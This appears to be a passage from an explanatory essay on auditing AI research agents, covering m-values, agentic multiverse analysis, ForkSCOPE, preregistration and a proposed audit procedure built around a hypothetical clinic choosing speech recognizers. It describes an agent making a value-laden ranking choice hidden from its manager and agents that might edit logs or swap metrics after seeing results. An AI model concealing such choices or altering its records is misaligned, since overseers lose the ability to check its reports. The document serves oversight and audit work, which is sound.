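Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to measure how unusual a reported result is. An analysis path is the full set of choices that leads from the data to a claim, and the m-value is the probability that another defensible path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. It resembles a p-value, except that it varies the analysis of the same data instead of imagining new data.

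Suppose a ministry's agent reports that immigration lowers support for welfare. An auditor has other agents run 200 defensible analyses of the same data, and 7 of them give an estimate at least as negative as the reported one. Then

*m* = 7 / 200 = 0.035

so only 3.5% of the sampled analyses gave such a strong negative result.

This calculation assumes that the auditor decided beforehand to look only at negative results. If a strong positive result would have been just as notable, the auditor should double the figure, to 0.07. With 200 independent paths, the 0.035 estimate has a standard error of √(0.035 × 0.965 / 200), or about 0.013, so the true value could easily be 0.02 or 0.05. If the 200 paths came from two agents that tried 100 models each, they would not be independent, and the uncertainty would be greater.

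Miao and colleagues estimate m-values with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and one of a researcher with no stated belief.
2. Several agents work from each description and log every model they try, including those they would not have reported.
3. Other agents criticize and repair the analyses, and a reviewer removes any that still have serious errors.
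4. The auditor counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported claim.

For the immigration question, this took 60 agent runs and cost about $100. It left 4,392 analyses to compare with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the agents' analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and about 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

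Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses had also gone through a round of statistical repairs, which may have made their results less extreme. But the result doesn't seem to depend much on which model ran the agents. When the team rebuilt the comparison with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human analysis fell below 0.05.

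An m-value can't show whether an unusual choice was bad. A ministry that runs only unemployment benefits should want an analysis of unemployment benefits, even if most analysts would average all six programs. A typical result can also rest on a value-laden choice if most analysts make the same one.

### Recovering the choices from code

An auditor who finds an unusual result still has to work out which choice produced it. One way is to give new agents the reported method and let them fill in what the report leaves out. Bertran and colleagues did this with the documented method of one human team from the soccer study. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices mattered little. Widely scattered estimates would have meant that the description was missing something important.

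*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) recovers choices from the analysts' scripts and reports. Its software first uses a language model to label each line of a script as part of a decision or not, then links each decision to any sentence in the report that mentions it. It groups decisions from different analyses if swapping one for another would not change what the analysis did. To identify rival decisions, the model checks whether one competent analyst could make both in the same script. For example, an analyst can't both count players with medium skin tone as dark-skinned and leave them out of the main comparison, so these are two answers to one question. A person reviews the cases the software can't settle.

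ForkSCOPE found 317 decision points across 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. That rate is uncertain because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the analyses. When given only the reports, the software recovered about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human analysts'.

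Auditors often start from a fixed list of choices, which makes analyses easier to compare but can leave out important choices. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories to classify the AI analysts' decisions, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted did not fit any of them. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decision points in their map had no counterpart in the earlier study's list, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. They also point to a case in the earlier study where a decision outside the list changed the conclusion.

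One choice associated with the verdict was how to handle players with medium skin tone. This choice helps determine whose treatment counts as evidence of bias, even though it looks like data cleaning. The association doesn't prove that the choice changed any verdict, because analysts who chose differently may also have differed in other ways.

The map is only partly stable. Repeated runs on identical input produced between 281 and 317 decision points. Most of the variation was in rare points, and all 40 points that more than 10 analyses reached in one build of the map also appeared in a second, independent build.

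### Agentic multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis to see how much the conclusion depends on their choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents do this for ten published studies from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous.

They first ran a pilot in which 150 agents analyzed the same stock-market data and then read the five highest-rated reports. Many agents simply copied what they saw. Of those that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In the main method, therefore, each agent has a separate job and no agent checks its own work:

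- One agent reproduces the published result. A person has already confirmed which claim to test.
- A second lists every choice a competent researcher would face, with all the plausible options.
- A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test before any results exist.
- A fourth writes and runs the code for every selected combination.
- A fifth checks that code, and the work stops until its author has dealt with any serious error.
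- The remaining agents look up how the original authors discussed the decisive choices, and write the report.

The agents ran 1,755 analyses, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study. An analysis supported the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign and was statistically significant under the chosen test. The table shows five of the ten studies.

| Study | Analyses | Same sign | Same sign and significant | What mattered most |
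|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | How the outcome was defined |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The level at which standard errors were calculated |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Whether the comparison group included units already treated |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 90 of the 91 supporting analyses also found an "effect" before the treatment |

The percentages need interpretation. In Study J, for example, nearly half of the analyses supported the conclusion, but the effect appeared before its supposed cause, which suggests that the comparison was flawed.

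The original authors said little or nothing about many of the choices that mattered most. In five of the ten papers, an explicit assurance about the method or its robustness failed when the agents checked it. When authors identified an important choice and defended it, the check often supported them.

Gao and Xiao then repeated the whole process with a model from another company. The two versions reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. They gave the same rating to 74% of the matched options about estimation, but to only 60% of those about what to measure and on whom, where value-laden choices are more likely to fall.

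The scoring rule also limits what the method can reveal about values. If an option changes the quantity that the study estimates, the validating agent labels it as a different question and leaves it out of the score. That is sensible for testing a published claim about a fixed quantity, but for the clinic, average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group are different quantities. An audit that fixed average accuracy as the quantity would never count an analysis that used accuracy for the worst-served group, so it would miss the choice that matters most to patients with accent 2. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the method can't establish whether the original measures were valid.

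### Committing to a plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends it for experiments in which AI agents are the participants. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, in 2,430 versions of an experiment that varied the model, the wording and other details. The results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to the reverse effect, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

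Researchers who use Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding responses and the main statistical test. They must also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried. They can plan for surprises by writing rules such as "if accuracy is below 20%, use a longer context". They can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

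A research agent could register a plan in the same way before it starts work. This would make it harder to swap one metric for another after seeing the results, because anyone could compare the plan with the logs. For the clinic, the plan could require the agent to consult the manager if accuracy differs between accents by more than five points.

Some economists have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because researchers can run hundreds and report one. A more serious problem is that researchers can explore first and then register whatever worked. Disclosing pilot runs makes this riskier, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie. With an agent, complete logs would help, as long as the agent can't edit them.

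Preregistration also can't establish that the principal approved the plan. The clinic's agent could register "rank the recognizers by average accuracy", follow the plan exactly and recommend model A, and the manager would have no more reason than before to think about accents. Registering a plan prevents a choice from changing unnoticed, but the original choice may have been value-laden.

### When every run makes the same choice

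Rerunning the work reveals a choice only if some runs make it differently. AIDE's runs all ignored skin tone, so comparing them would not reveal that choice. If 200 agents all rank the clinic's recognizers by average accuracy and differ only in how they clean the audio, nearly all may recommend A. An auditor who looks at how much the recommendations vary will conclude that the recommendation is robust, without learning whether it depends on ranking by average accuracy.

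In the pilot by Gao and Xiao, agents estimated how trading volume in a large stock fund had changed. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, and the middle half of all their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. In a second test with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, and the spread shrank to 1.7 points. An auditor who used only Codex would have thought the question had a fairly stable answer.

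Agents can also share a default that human experts don't. All 150 pilot agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. This may be partly because the task asked for an average change per year.

ForkSCOPE has the same limitation. To identify important disagreements, Balaji and colleagues calculate the effective number of options at each decision point, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses that choose each option. If 95% of analyses choose one option and 5% another, this is 1 / (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.1, which is below their cutoff of 1.5, so the software would not highlight the choice. An auditor could still find it in the full map. But if no agent compares accents, the software can't detect the omission because no line of code corresponds to it.

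Listing options before running anything is more promising. The listing agent used by Gao and Xiao inspects the data, so a column of skin-tone labels might prompt it to suggest a comparison across skin tones. Without that column, only someone who already cares about skin tone is likely to raise it.

### A proposed audit procedure

The following proposed procedure combines these methods with the two-part test for hidden choices. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

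1. List the choice points from the code and logs. Add omissions, such as columns the agent never used, groups it never compared, records it dropped and directions it abandoned. Asking the agent, as in Arcadia's check-ins, can add to the list but can't replace it.
2. Ask people with different stakes what they would have done at each point, and what is missing from the list. Do this before they see the results.
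3. Rerun the work, changing one choice at a time, and then try a few combinations that seem likely to matter.
4. Mark the choices that change the recommendation or who benefits from it.
5. Apply the two-part test to each marked choice. Could facts or method settle it? If not, did the principal approve it?
6. Check the answer about approval against the record of what the agent told the principal, including when it did so and which alternatives it mentioned.

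The manager had asked in advance that recordings stay on the clinic's own computers. Part of the result for the clinic might look like this.

| The agent's choice | Alternative and who proposed it | New recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every word equally | Count only medical terms (a doctor) | Still A | No further action |
| Split audio at pauses | Cut it into 60-second pieces (an engineer) | B | Technical: check how the clinic's software splits audio |
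| Exclude recognizers that use outside servers | Allow them (the finance office) | A third model, C | Value-laden and approved |
| Rank by average accuracy | Rank by accuracy for the worst-served group (a patient with accent 2) | B | Value-laden and hidden: the manager saw only the average |

The auditor can then show the manager the result under each ranking rule and leave the choice to them.

### Keeping the cost down

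Short analyses are cheap to audit. Miao's immigration runs cost $1.68 each, and ForkSCOPE cost $804 for 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each. Long projects can cost far more. Repeating a $3,000 project in full for ten alternatives could cost $30,000, and testing every combination of ten two-way choices would take 1,024 runs.

Many value-laden choices come late in the work, however. An auditor can change the ranking rule, a threshold or the contents of the report without repeating the experiments, if the agent saved its results for each patient group. Checking the ranking rule for the clinic takes a minute with a spreadsheet. Switching to a different subproblem or training a model for a different goal takes much more work, so an auditor could first try those alternatives on a small scale.

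People's time may cost more than the computing. Interviewing patients, doctors and managers for every analysis would be excessive, but one set of interviews could serve many projects at the same clinic. An organization could also reserve full audits for decisions that are hard to reverse and for a random sample of the rest.

### Who chooses the alternatives

Whoever chooses the alternatives can influence an audit's result. Suppose an auditor compares recognizers A and B using three ways of averaging over all patients, which favor A, and one rule about the worst-served group, which favors B. A wins in 75% of the analyses. If the auditor adds five slightly different versions of the worst-served-group rule, A's share falls to 3 out of 9, or 33%, although neither recognizer has changed. The auditor should therefore report which choices change the recommendation rather than treat the percentage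 as a vote.

The manager shouldn't control the list of alternatives, because a manager who has never thought about accents won't include them. The agent's developer may prefer alternatives that make the agent look reliable. It would be better to let affected people add alternatives and require the auditor to explain any rejection in writing. The auditor could also preregister the list before rerunning anything, as Vaccaro suggests for researchers testing many versions of an experiment.

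Someone still has to decide which alternatives are defensible, and competent judges will disagree. For study H, Gao and Xiao found that none of the analyses supported the published conclusion under the significance test their first model chose. Their second model chose a different test, and 38% of its analyses supported the conclusion. An audit should report this kind of disagreement, because a single percentage would hide it.

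### Auditors that share the agent's defaults

An AI auditor may overlook the same things as the agent it audits. Bertran and colleagues warn that models may inherit blind spots from their training data. Using models from several companies helps, but those models are trained on much of the same text. In Gao and Xiao's study I, the first model controlled for existing trends in every analysis, but the second never proposed this control. As a result, 46% of the second model's analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% of the first's. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an alternative made the conclusion look more robust than it was.

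Developers could measure this weakness by testing auditors on projects with known hidden choices. For example, they could remove every trace of a comparison between patient groups from a project and see whether the auditor lists it as missing. If two auditors each find 60% of such omissions, together they would find 84% if their misses are independent. If they miss the same ones, the second auditor adds nothing, and the clinic would do better to spend the money on talking to patients.
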